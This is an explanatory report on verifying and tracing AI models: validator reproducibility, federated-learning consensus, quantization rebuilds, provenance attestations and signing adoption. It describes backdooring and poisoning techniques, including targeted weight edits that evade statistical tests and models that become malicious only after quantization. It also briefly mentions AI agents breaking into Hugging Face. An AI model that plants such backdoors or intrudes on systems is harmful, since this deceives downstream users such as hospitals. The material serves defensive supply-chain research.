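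The researchers generated about 7,000 images with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. They ran each prompt about seven times with the same settings on a mix of GPUs. For the standard version, 95.0% of the hashes matched the most common result exactly, and 99.8% matched within the tolerance. For the least consistent version, the figures were 80.2% and 97.7%. If each of three honest validators has a 97.7% chance of a match, the probability that at least two match is 3 × 0.977² × 0.023 + 0.977³, or 99.8%. With seven validators, a majority will match 99.999% of the time.

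The researchers also estimated how often a cheat who skipped the work could pass by submitting a different image made from the same prompt. Fewer than 0.0267% of such pairs matched. They didn't test a cheat who does the work and then alters a detail, such as a word on a sign. A hash based on a small grey grid could easily miss that change.

Text was easier to reproduce. Each of five language models gave the same answers on four machines when it always chose the most probable next token or searched for the most probable sequence. The answers differed with random sampling. Kim and colleagues expect rare mismatches even without sampling, when two tokens are almost equally likely.

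Training was harder to reproduce, even on a very small scale. The researchers taught an image generator one new "word", made up of 768 numbers, from a few pictures. They fixed six sources of randomness, including the order of the data, but some runs still diverged. Copying the original trainer's intermediate result to the other machines every 300 steps kept the runs nearly identical.

To check example-7b this way, each validator would have to repeat all the training of its 7 billion numbers. The group would also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and an attacker might be able to hide a change within that margin. With a cryptographic proof, validators would not have to repeat the training, but Kim and colleagues write that such a proof often takes the trainer 10,000 times as much work. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, list two other options: a period during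 which anyone may challenge a result, and a statement produced by secure hardware that it ran the computation.

All these methods show at most that the stated data and program produced the model. If the data is poisoned, every honest validator will reproduce the same poisoned model. The validators also have to control the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can plant a back door by tampering with those alone.

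### Training one model together

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each one trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the weights, called an update. A central server usually combines the updates. Without a server, participants often combine only their neighbours' updates, so their models drift apart. A dishonest participant can also send different updates to different neighbours.

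*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) proposes DFL-C, a design that adds a consensus protocol to each round of training. DFL-C assumes that participants can verify who sent a message and that every message eventually arrives. As with a ledger, fewer than a third of participants may be Byzantine.

In each round, all participants train the current model on their own data and send their updates to everyone. The protocol then selects a common set of updates, leaving out those from anyone caught sending conflicting versions. With ten participants, three of them Byzantine, the set contains at least seven updates, at least four of them from honest participants. Every honest participant applies the same formula to this set, so they should all get the same model, provided their machines also round numbers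 the same way.

The formula gives more weight to participants with high trust scores. A participant's score rises if its update resembles those closest to it and if its updates have changed smoothly over recent rounds. The latest round counts for 20% of the score and the previous score for 80%. A participant caught sending conflicting updates gets a score of zero for a set number of rounds.

The researchers tested DFL-C with 4 to 13 participants on image classifiers much smaller than example-7b. They compared it with BALANCE, an earlier design in which participants use only their neighbours' updates. The table shows accuracy with ten participants when attackers trained on false labels.

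| Training data | DFL-C | BALANCE, average (worst to best participant) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, evenly distributed | 88.6% | 82% (75% to 87%) |
| Clothing pictures, very unevenly distributed | 68.3% | 55% (35% to 69%) |
| Colour photographs, evenly distributed | 55.9% | 51% (43% to 56%) |
| Colour photographs, very unevenly distributed | 45.7% | 36% (19% to 48%) |

Without attackers, DFL-C reached 89.1% on the evenly distributed clothing pictures, so the attack lowered this by only half a percentage point. Part of its lead over BALANCE probably comes from the set-up, since each BALANCE participant received updates from only five neighbours. The number of attackers is also unclear. The paper allows up to a third of the participants, rounded up, to be attackers. With ten participants that would be four, one more than the protocol tolerates.

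Both designs kept the success rate of a known back-door attack near zero. The attack adds a visible pattern to some training images and gives them a false label. Li and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the trust scores for future work. Such an attacker could behave well for many rounds and then submit a harmful update that stays close to the honest ones. The scores may also penalise an honest hospital with unusual patients, because its updates will differ from everyone else's.

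Agreeing on the updates took tens of milliseconds for the smallest model and up to tens of seconds for the larger ones. The number of messages grows quickly as participants join, and Li and colleagues limit their claim of practicality to groups of up to about 13.

### What a group can verify and what it can only vote on

Members of a group can verify a claim if each of them can run the same check and get the same answer, but otherwise they can only compare opinions.

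| Claim about a release | What members can verify | What they can only vote on |
|---|---|---|
| These are the approved files | Hashes and signatures | Whether the signers reviewed them carefully |
| The model scores 90% on a test | The score, if the test is public and the settings are fixed | Whether the test covers the dangers that matter |
| This data and program produced the model | The result of a repeated run, within a tolerance | Whether the data is trustworthy |
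| This training example is correct | That it matches the recorded hash | Whether its label is right |
| The model has no back door | Its answers to the inputs they try | Whether other inputs would be safe |

Voting works best when the validators make different mistakes. Ten validators who use similar tests will overlook the same trigger, and requiring seven votes instead of six won't change that. The hub would gain more from validators who test different languages, subjects and uses.

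A back door is much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. If one reviewer finds the phrase that makes example-7b recommend the drug, the others can enter it and see the answer. A sensible approval rule would therefore let a single reviewer stop a release by supplying a harmful example that others can reproduce, even if everyone else has voted to accept the release.

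## Tracing quantized and fine-tuned models to their source

Even if reviewers find nothing wrong with example-lab/example-7b and the maintainers sign it, many users will run a version that neither group has examined. Someone who wants the model on a laptop usually downloads a quantized version, with weights stored less precisely to save memory. A hospital may prefer a fine-tuned version, which somebody has trained further on medical texts. The weights of these derived models have different hashes from the original's, so the maintainers' signature doesn't cover them. Spoczynski and Melara point out that each quantization or fine-tuning step requires new hashes and a new signature.

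### What a signature on the copy proves

Quantizing example-7b from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks it from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, plus some overhead. The quantization program divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. With a scale of 0.1, it stores a weight of 0.32 as the code 3, and the model later calculates with 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The program searches for the scale that keeps these rounding errors small. Publishers often also give it an importance matrix, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text, so that it can favour accuracy in the weights that most affect the output.

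Suppose a volunteer called quick-quants quantizes example-7b, changes a few codes so that the model recommends a certain drug, then signs and uploads the result. The signature is valid and proves that quick-quants released this file and that nobody has altered it since. The maintainers' signature covers the original weights, but no signature covers their conversion into the quantized file.

Someone else could check the quantization by repeating it on the signed weights and comparing hashes. Software developers call this a reproducible build, and it works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system. Liu and Tsai investigated whether it works for quantized models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

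### What 198 repositories disclose

The study covers GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weight file. They asked four questions about one typical file in each of the remaining 198.

1. Can other people get the full-precision weights?
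2. Did the publisher record the quantization program and its version?
3. Can other people get the importance matrix, if the publisher used one?
4. Did the publisher record the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor?

None of the 198 repositories met all four conditions. GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own. The researchers therefore searched the model cards too. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler or the processor. For up to 148 repositories, this record of version and environment was the only thing missing. (That count is generous, because for a fine-tuned model it accepts the weights of the parent model.)

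Given the rate of 0/198, someone who rebuilds a file and gets a different result from the published one can't tell whether the cause is tampering or a different compiler. The rate doesn't mean that anyone has tampered with these files or that nobody could reproduce them. A patient checker can still try likely settings until one gives a match.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild quantized files from four repositories published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository contains the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and each model card names the llama.cpp release. The researchers tried two files from each repository, one with roughly four bits per weight and one with eight. Using only the information on the cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

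One of the two things the cards left out was the exact recipe. A card may give the type as "Q4_K_M", a standard preset, even though the publisher has kept some parts of the network at higher precision. The researchers could copy the precision of each part from the published file's header. When they rebuilt all 23 published versions of the smallest model, every one matched with the recipe and none matched without it.

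The other omission was a compiler setting that affects rounding. Many processors can multiply and add in one step and round only once. If a computer keeps three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 becomes 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A combined step subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0088. During quantization, a difference this small can change a block's scale and the codes stored for it.

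Once the researchers supplied both the recipe and the setting, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. On an ARM processor, five matched. Two of the other three differed there only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which doesn't affect the model. The remaining file came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its quantization code to the machine that compiles it, and none of six configurations reproduced it. (All these comparisons cover the weights, not the whole file, because llama.cpp also writes local folder names into it.)

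For new files, publishers could avoid the rounding problem by telling the compiler not to combine the two steps. In a separate test, the researchers quantized a model with 1.5 billion parameters in four ways on an ARM computer and an x86 computer. Three of the four results differed between the machines with the default settings, but all four were identical when the researchers switched off combined steps. The change raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is within the measurement error, although the researchers measured it for only one model and one type of quantization. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

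The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. The researchers ran the same model on the same sample text with the same llama.cpp release, but none of the matrix's 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only 0.0055%, yet quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of numbers). Publishers therefore need to supply the matrix and include its hash in what they sign.

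### Tolerating small differences

A check that accepts nearly identical rebuilt files can catch crude tampering but miss changes to a smaller share of the weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an honest difference in the rounding setting changed 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Tampering that moves a stored code up or down by one step typically shifts a weight about 20 times as far. A test that counted these larger shifts caught every case in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been randomly tampered with. An attacker who stayed below that level could hide about two million changes.

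Liu and Tsai then showed that an attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. In the model they tested, each token has a row of numbers that affects how likely the model is to produce it. They altered one token's row in steps too small for the test to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit also evaded their two other statistical tests. The method failed on one of three prompts, so changing a single row isn't always enough. Even so, a hospital can't rely on a test that misses such edits. An exact comparison of hashes would catch even one changed bit.

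### Rebuilding only a sample

A verifier could save work by rebuilding randomly chosen blocks instead of the whole file. If m of the N blocks have been altered and the verifier checks k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−km/N).

Suppose 10 of 10,000 blocks are altered. With 3,000 checks, km/N is 3, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the verifier has at least a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. The formula slightly underestimates this chance. The exact figure is 97%, and about 2,590 checks are enough for 95%. If only one block is altered, the verifier has to check 9,500 of the 10,000 for a 95% chance of detecting it.

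Example-7b would have about 27 million blocks of 256 weights each. Finding tampering in 100 of them with the same confidence could take about 810,000 checks, so sampling works worst against small, targeted edits. Each check also requires the corresponding original weights. If the maintainers signed only one hash per weight file, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to confirm that those weights are genuine. Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding the whole file where possible.

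A hospital that does this no longer needs the copy from quick-quants, because it has made its own. Rebuilding helps other users only if they can learn the result. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders sign their results and publish them in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to reveal a bad copy, and anyone who doubts the report can repeat the work.

### Chaining two attestations

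Anyone rebuilding a model needs to know exactly what to repeat. A publisher can tell them in a provenance attestation, a signed statement that lists the inputs, the tool and the output, with hashes wherever possible. Suppose a medical group fine-tunes example-7b, and quick-quants then quantizes the group's model. Their two attestations might contain the following, shown with toy hashes.

| | Fine-tuning | Quantization |
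|---|---|---|
| Signer | The medical group | quick-quants |
| Source model | 54 | 71 |
| Other input | Training texts (12) | Importance matrix (29) |
| Tool and settings | Training script (83), random seed | llama.cpp release, recipe, compiler settings |
| Output | 71 | 31 |

A hospital that downloads the quantized model computes its hash, 31, and looks for an attestation with that output. It finds the one from quick-quants, which lists 71 as the source. The medical group's attestation lists 71 as its output and 54 as its source, which is the root hash that the five maintainers signed. At each step, the hospital checks that the signature is valid and that it accepts this signer for this kind of work. The format planned for version 2 of model_signing could hold both attestations in one file.

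If a mirror swaps the quantized model for another, the new file's hash won't be 31 and the chain will break. If the maintainers withdraw the release with root 54, the hospital can also use the chain to see that its own model descends from that release. Google similarly argues that when someone finds a flaw in training software, such records show which models need retraining.

However, the chain is reliable only if its signers are honest. If quick-quants alters some codes and signs an attestation for the altered file, all the hashes still match. Someone has to repeat the quantization to detect this, or the attestation has to come from a party with less reason to lie.

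### Three ways to record provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification for recording how software was produced. The service that runs the job makes the record, not the person who requests it. If quick-quants uses a build service to quantize a model, the service records the output's hash, the settings quick-quants supplied and the inputs the service fetched. If someone altered the output afterwards, it would no longer match the record. The hospital has to trust everything behind the service's name, including its software, hardware and operators. It should also accept only particular pairs of signer and service, so that one company can't vouch for work done on another's machines.

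Google proposed applying this method to models by treating training as a build and datasets as its dependencies. It noted that existing build services suit only training that doesn't require GPUs or similar chips. Quantization with llama.cpp runs on ordinary processors, so these services seem suitable for it if they have room for the files. Even at Build Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input, so a record could omit the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai suggest a version of the specification for quantization that would require records to include the matrix and the build environment.

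Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) designed *Atlas*, a framework from Intel Labs, to reduce the trust that users place in whoever runs the computers. They assume that a rented computing service may skip training steps or poison the data, and that hubs and model producers may also be dishonest. Atlas runs each job in an isolated area of the processor, hashes every input and output, and signs the record with a key generated inside that area. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, which links them into a chain. A log based on Sigstore's Rekor stores the records and the expected hashes. Verifiers still have to trust the log's operator, the processor and the system that issues identities.

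The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and a model that ranks search results. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, but they call these measurements preliminary. They also say that integrating hardware attestation for GPUs is an unsolved problem, which matters because people usually fine-tune large models on GPUs.

The third proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), covers the whole life of a model, from its training data to each answer it gives. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not an IETF standard. In the first version, from March 2026, the quantization record contains hashes of the source model, the output and the quantization program, plus the rounding error for each layer. Under the draft, users should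 reject a model whose rounding errors exceed a set limit.

An error limit has the same weakness as the statistical tests, since a small targeted edit can stay below it. Liu and Tsai also object that the draft doesn't require the importance matrix, and that a hash of the quantization program isn't enough to build an equivalent program for another type of computer. Users would have to believe each signer's claims. Sharif acknowledges that a thief who obtained the provider's main key could forge the entire chain.

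| | What it records | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Output, settings, known inputs, build service | The build service and its staff |
| Atlas | All inputs and outputs, state of the machine, links to earlier records | The processor's maker, the log's operator, the issuer of identities |
| The IETF draft | Source, output, program, error per layer, links from training data to answers | Each signer and the holder of the provider's main key |

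### Hardware that vouches for the work

Atlas uses an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, where the server's operator normally can't read or change what happens. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. Code inside the environment can add the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A hospital could then learn that a particular quantization program ran on genuine hardware, read model 71 and produced model 31, without repeating the work. The medical group could use the same method for training texts that it isn't allowed to publish.

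The processor's signed report shows that the program ran, but not that the program does its job correctly. The report also describes the environment only as it was at the start. If an attacker exploits a flaw in PyTorch while the job is running, the attacker may be able to change the weights in memory, and the report will not show the change.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a program that monitors for such changes. It works in four steps.

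1. Before the job starts, a compiler adds a check to almost every instruction that writes to memory, and to jumps whose destination isn't fixed in advance.
2. A monitor in a protected part of the environment sets a status value to 1.
3. If any code outside the requested operation tries to write to its output, the monitor changes the status to 0.
4. The monitor puts the status and the hashes of the input and output into the report that the hardware signs.

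Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with simple neural networks. These models are far simpler than example-7b, so the slowdown for a language model is unknown. EVOLVE and Atlas both leave out physical attacks on the processor and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

If a step is repeatable, repeating it provides better evidence than hardware attestation, because anyone with the inputs can do it on their choice of equipment without trusting a manufacturer's keys. Hardware attestation is the better option when the data is private or the result varies from run to run. Neither method reveals whether the source model was already harmful. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-precision model whose malicious behaviour appears only after honest quantization to GGUF. Reviewers could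 miss this behaviour if they test only the original, so they should test the quantized copies too.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

Quantization is relatively easy to repeat because the program makes no random choices and processes each block separately, so an error in one block doesn't spread to the next. Fine-tuning may take thousands of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny rounding difference early on can grow. Kim and colleagues saw some training runs diverge even after they had fixed the random choices. The importance matrix also came out differently on other processors, although computing it requires only running a finished model on some text.

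Anyone repeating the medical group's work would also need comparable GPUs and the training texts, which the group may have to keep private. A cryptographic proof would remove the need to repeat the work, but Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proofs that take 518 to 4,200 times as long as ordinary training for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

The medical group can make its work easier to check by publishing an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to the original model. LoRA is a common method for making one. The original files stay unchanged, so the maintainers' signature still covers them, and only the adapter's history is uncertain. The group should sign the adapter together with the hash of the exact model it belongs to. A malicious adapter can still change how the model behaves, but reviewers know which weights to examine.

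Many existing models come with no attestations, but researchers can look for signs of ancestry in their weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method that compares two models' parameters, or features computed from them, to infer whether one came from the other. This could help settle a dispute over whether someone built a product on example-7b. It wouldn't help a hospital decide whether the copy from quick-quants is faithful, because a copy with a few altered codes still descends from example-7b.

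## What signing and consensus cost collaborators, and who has adopted them

A chain of attestations protects the hospital only if everyone along it signs and somebody checks the signatures. Almost nobody on Hugging Face signed their commits in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined about 100,000 public model repositories there with at least five commits. These repositories received 2.02 million commits that year, of which about 1,240 were signed. Hugging Face's website marked 296 as verified, or roughly one commit in 6,800.

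The researchers made similar counts for three services that distribute ordinary software.

| Service | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with its own signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
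| Hugging Face (models) | None stated | 0.06% | 23.9% |

Docker Hub's score is perfect partly because the researchers counted every signature they found there as valid. They did this because its tool won't upload a bad signature.

Outsiders couldn't check the Hugging Face signatures themselves. Git's command for this needs the signer's public key, and Hugging Face collects its users' keys without publishing them. The researchers asked its engineers for access, but the engineers declined. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on the company's forum, a reply says that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it. Without the keys, the researchers had to rely on the website's badge and couldn't find out why the other 940 or so signatures failed.

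Hugging Face still offers commit signing. Its *Signing commits with GPG* says the company added the feature for business customers who wanted finer-grained security, and to give benchmark results a verifiable source. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count.

More recently, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits of ordinary code in World of Code, a research archive of public Git history. The 33% share on GitHub mentioned earlier overstates how often developers sign commits themselves, because GitHub automatically signs changes people make on its website. After excluding those changes and the work of bots, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* found correct signatures on only 9.65% of the remaining 399,520 commits.

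### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and each signed model has a badge on its page. Users who want to check a model must download the signature and run model_signing themselves. NVIDIA's instructions tell them to fetch the certificate from NGC too, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

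Cohere, which develops language models, announced on 30 October 2025 that it had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face (*Securing AI supply chains*, 2025). IBM also signs its Granite models there, but calls this an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. These were the publishers' own decisions and don't mean that Hugging Face checks anything.

It is harder to establish how far Kaggle has adopted signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) described a "prototyped implementation" and an experiment, but also listed Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated OMS. A year later, Mihai Maruseac told OpenSSF's podcast that Kaggle's upload library signs each model and its servers verify the signature. He didn't say how many models this covers or whether every uploader has the feature. Kaggle has therefore gone beyond a proposal, but it is too early to say that its models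 are generally signed.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to verify OMS signatures. When the podcast's host asked about adoption, Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle, and he said the project still needed hubs to adopt it. This is indirect evidence, and Hugging Face may have plans it hasn't announced. The security change in Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for June lets developers publish models automatically from GitHub or GitLab without storing an access token there. That removes one token that could be stolen, but it doesn't give downloaders a new way to verify a model.

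### Looking after keys

Over 99% of the signature failures on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023 involved a public key that had expired, that its owner had revoked, or that the researchers couldn't find or use. Only four of the eight public key servers that the researchers tried worked reliably, which made keys harder to find.

A key can expire after a publisher signs with it, which isn't the publisher's mistake. But 16.8% of the Maven files with expired keys were signed after the expiry date, so careful users should reject those signatures even though the publishers did the work of signing.

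Keyless signing removes much of this work. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about Sigstore with 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen of the practitioners worked in organisations that used it. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said, "It really is just one command to sign something". Six participants' teams had signed nothing before they adopted Sigstore.

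The complaints came mostly from people who needed to sign a lot, or in private. Four participants had hit rate limits on signing with Sigstore's public service. A company can avoid the limits by running its own copy of the service, but only two participants had managed to, and others found too little documentation or help. Six participants had trouble with the documentation in general.

These counts don't show how common each problem is among developers. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and recommendations, starting with people close to the in-toto project, and some participants worked at companies whose staff had helped to create Sigstore. The researchers also tried to add a survey but got seven usable responses in five months. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) offers little independent confirmation, because the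 two studies probably share most of their interviews. It covers practitioners from 13 organisations, and *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives the number of practitioners as 18.

Neither sample represents the five maintainers of example-lab/example-7b. Kalu and colleagues suggest that volunteers, small teams and beginners may have different needs. A volunteer is unlikely to reach Sigstore's limits, but has no colleague to ask when signing fails.

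### A name in a permanent log

Under keyless signing, a maintainer's e-mail address may go into a public log that nobody can edit. Of the six interviewees who had concerns about Sigstore's log, five mentioned privacy. They worried mainly about their companies, since an entry can reveal a product before its launch.

Volunteers may also resist signing because Sigstore can publish their email addresses. Strangers can use a published address to harass a maintainer or pressure them to accept a change, and attackers can use it to identify which account to steal. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore signing to RubyGems and Crates.io, which distribute packages for the Ruby and Rust languages, had both stalled partly over privacy.

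A maintainer could open a separate account under an invented name, but that adds another account to protect, and people tend to reuse passwords or skip multi-factor authentication on accounts they care less about. A separate account also comes too late for someone whose harassment starts after their real address is in the log.

A simpler option for groups is to sign under one shared address, as IBM does for Granite, so that no employee's name appears in the log. The five maintainers could do the same, or sign from a publishing script. But a shared identity counts as one signer, so it can't show that three of the five approved a release.

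### How Speranza hides a signer

Speranza lets a user's software verify that an authorised person signed a release without identifying them. It uses commitments, which hide a value and prevent whoever made them from later claiming to have hidden a different one.

To commit to an identity, Speranza converts it to a number m, picks a secret random number r and computes G^m × H^r, where G and H are fixed public numbers. As in the CoSi example, suppose G is 2 and each result is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose also that H is 3. If the maintainer's identity is 4 and the secret number is 9, then 2^4 × 3^9 gives 12. The same identity with the secret number 2 gives 6. Someone who sees only the 12 can't tell which identity it hides, because identity 5 with the secret number 2 also gives 12.

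A release would then go through four steps.

1. The hub privately records who may sign example-7b and publishes only the commitment 12.
2. The maintainer logs in, and the certificate authority issues a certificate containing the commitment 6 instead of an e-mail address.
3. The maintainer signs the release and attaches a proof that 12 and 6 hide the same identity.
4. The user's software looks up the 12 in the hub's public record, then checks the proof and the signature.

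The software divides 12 by 6, which cancels the 2^4 in both commitments and leaves only a power of 3. The result, 2, is 3^7, where 7 is the difference between the two secret numbers. The maintainer proves they know 7 without revealing it, using a challenge and a response much as CoSi's witnesses do. If the identities were different, a power of G would also remain, and with numbers of realistic size the signer couldn't complete the proof.

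Signing and checking take little computing time. On a desktop computer, for a service with 3.2 million packages, signing took 0.40 milliseconds and checking took 0.37 milliseconds. Looking up a commitment takes about 1.6 KiB of data even with 10 million packages, whereas downloading the whole record would take about 300 MiB. Adding commitments to Sigstore's certificate authority took 115 lines of new code and changes to five existing lines, though Merrill and colleagues say a production version would need more testing.

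Speranza's main drawback for maintainers is that they can't search the log for signatures made in their name, because each certificate contains a fresh commitment. If an attacker controls the certificate authority, has stolen a maintainer's hub account and knows who the maintainer is, the attacker can publish as that maintainer without anyone noticing, whereas in Sigstore's log the false certificate would appear under the maintainer's real name. The hub and the certificate authority still know who everybody is.

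This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a volunteer who would otherwise sign nothing, but it is a worse one for a company that already monitors the log.

### Waiting for colleagues, and people who don't sign

Most of the delay in threshold approval comes from waiting for people to review. Suppose one maintainer has a release ready, and each of the other four has an even chance of reviewing it on any given day. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the release gets the two other signatures it needs within one day 69% of the time and within two days 95% of the time. Under a 4-of-5 rule, these figures fall to 31% and 74%. The computers that check gittuf's rules or vote on a ledger entry add seconds or minutes.

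The wait for three maintainers to approve a release matters most when the release fixes a dangerous fault. The maintainers could let one person publish in an emergency, but a thief with that person's key could then publish by claiming an emergency. It would be safer to let any one maintainer withdraw a release but still require three to publish a new one.

The organisations that run a consensus ledger also have to keep it available. In the registry with ten operators, at least seven have to be working whenever somebody submits an entry. Each operator has to pay for its computer and the staff to maintain it for as long as anyone uses the registry.

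Strict signing rules can also shut out people who contribute only once. Suppose a student notices that example-7b's tokenizer mishandles her language and wants to submit a corrected file. If the repository accepts only signed commits, she must first set up a key or connect an account. Fewer than 20% of the GitHub committers in the study had any correctly signed commits, so such a rule would stop most newcomers at first.

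Maven Central requires signatures and still offers nearly 500,000 packages, but this is weak evidence that the requirement doesn't deter contributors, because the count excludes developers who gave up and published elsewhere. Companies and full-time developers may also tolerate more inconvenience than hobbyists sharing a fine-tuned model.

The maintainers can avoid the problem by reviewing the student's file and signing the change themselves. This takes time and makes them responsible for the change, as they would be anyway once they release the model. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can also contribute this way. Even a regular maintainer can remain pseudonymous by signing with a bare key, because users only need to know that the same key signed the earlier releases. A rule that every signer must have a verified name, however, excludes pseudonymous people.

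### Who pays and who is protected

Signing mostly protects the people who download a model, but its maintainers do most of the work. Maintainers also benefit because they can show that an altered copy isn't theirs. Attacks on other projects apparently don't persuade many maintainers to sign. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible rise in signing on the services they tested after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a company's widely used software. Signing on Docker Hub did rise after the site began to show more information about where images came from.

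The main obstacle seems to be signing for the first time. Outside Maven Central, a file was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier file in the same package had one. Some of this difference must come from the kind of person who chooses to sign, so persuading a reluctant publisher to sign once might not have the same effect.

These measures protect nobody if users don't verify what they download. Suppose 10,000 people download an altered copy of example-7b from the hub and 1% of them verify it. Verification directly protects about 100 people. It may also help the rest, because someone who finds the alteration can warn them, and the chance that none of the first 500 downloaders checks is only 0.7%. This works only if that person reports the failure and somebody takes it seriously. Checks by hub users don't help a hospital if a mirror sends it an altered copy that nobody else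 receives.

No figures seem to exist for how many people verify the models they download. For ordinary software, evidence from Maven Central suggests that few users check signatures. Researchers couldn't find the public key for 7.3% of its signatures in 2023, and another 4.2% had an unusable key. If many users had been checking, their complaints would probably have forced publishers to fix these problems.

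Monitoring is also neglected. The practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed hardly mentioned monitoring or witnesses, although the log's protection depends on both. One company avoided the log because it needed to verify files on offline computers. A stored inclusion proof is meant to allow this, so the problem may be the tools and their documentation more than the design.

### Signing at upload and checking at loading

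Hubs can spare publishers the work of signing by doing it for them. In the design OpenSSF describes for Kaggle, people upload models as before. The hub vouches for the uploader's account, signs through Sigstore and stores the signature with the model. The hub's rules determine who may sign for an organisation.

GitHub's experience suggests that signing by default can greatly increase the number of signatures. In the GitHub study, about 87% of the correct signatures were on changes made through GitHub's website and commits by bots, which the researchers later excluded. Developers had to opt in to Docker Hub's signing tool, which produced valid signatures but very few of them.

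The drawback is that users have to trust the hub. Anyone who steals a maintainer's upload token can upload files with a valid signature. An intruder on the hub's servers might be able to issue identity tokens and sign as anybody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did obtain a key for making identity tokens. If a lab abandons the name "example-lab" and the certificate contains only that name, whoever registers it next can sign as example-lab. The hub can prevent this by adding an account number that it never reuses.

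Automatic signing protects against mirrors and other copies that were altered after upload. It also leaves a log entry that the maintainers can find. This is a clear gain for the many publishers who would otherwise never sign. The maintainers of example-7b should add signatures made with keys or accounts that the hub doesn't control.

Verification could become automatic too. Maruseac suggests that PyTorch and similar frameworks could in future check a model before loading it, as could programs such as Ollama, which download a model the first time a user runs it. The Model Validation Operator already checks models on Kubernetes, but Sigstore introduced it as an early proof of concept. It also checks models only for programs that an administrator has labelled, so it skips any that the administrator forgets to label.

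A loading program needs a rule for unsigned models. If it refuses them, most of Hugging Face becomes unusable. If it shows a warning each time, people will learn to ignore it. A workable start would be to accept unsigned models but stop when a previously signed model loses its signature or the signer changes. This wouldn't protect a first download, but it would rarely interrupt anyone without a reason.

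### Leaving experiments unsigned

Strict rules are easiest to justify for official releases. The repositories in the 2023 count averaged about 20 commits each. If example-7b had 20 commits in a year and each needed three signatures, its maintainers would have to sign 60 times. Requiring signatures only for two official releases would reduce that to six. The maintainers would probably also check more carefully, since people who approve files every week soon stop reading them.

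Researchers have other good reasons to leave experiments unsigned. A researcher may save hundreds of intermediate versions and delete nearly all of them. Signing each one would mean hashing 14 GB again and adding a permanent public entry about work that may be abandoned. A signature could also make a half-finished model seem more authoritative than its makers intended.

The main objection is that an official release is built from unofficial files. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a saved checkpoint, from which the training then restarted. If that happened to example-7b, three maintainers could follow every rule and still approve the damaged result. The training server can guard against this by recording each checkpoint's hash when it saves the file and checking that the file still matches before training resumes. This doesn't require anyone to approve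 anything or publish a name, but the hashes must be stored where the saboteur can't change them.

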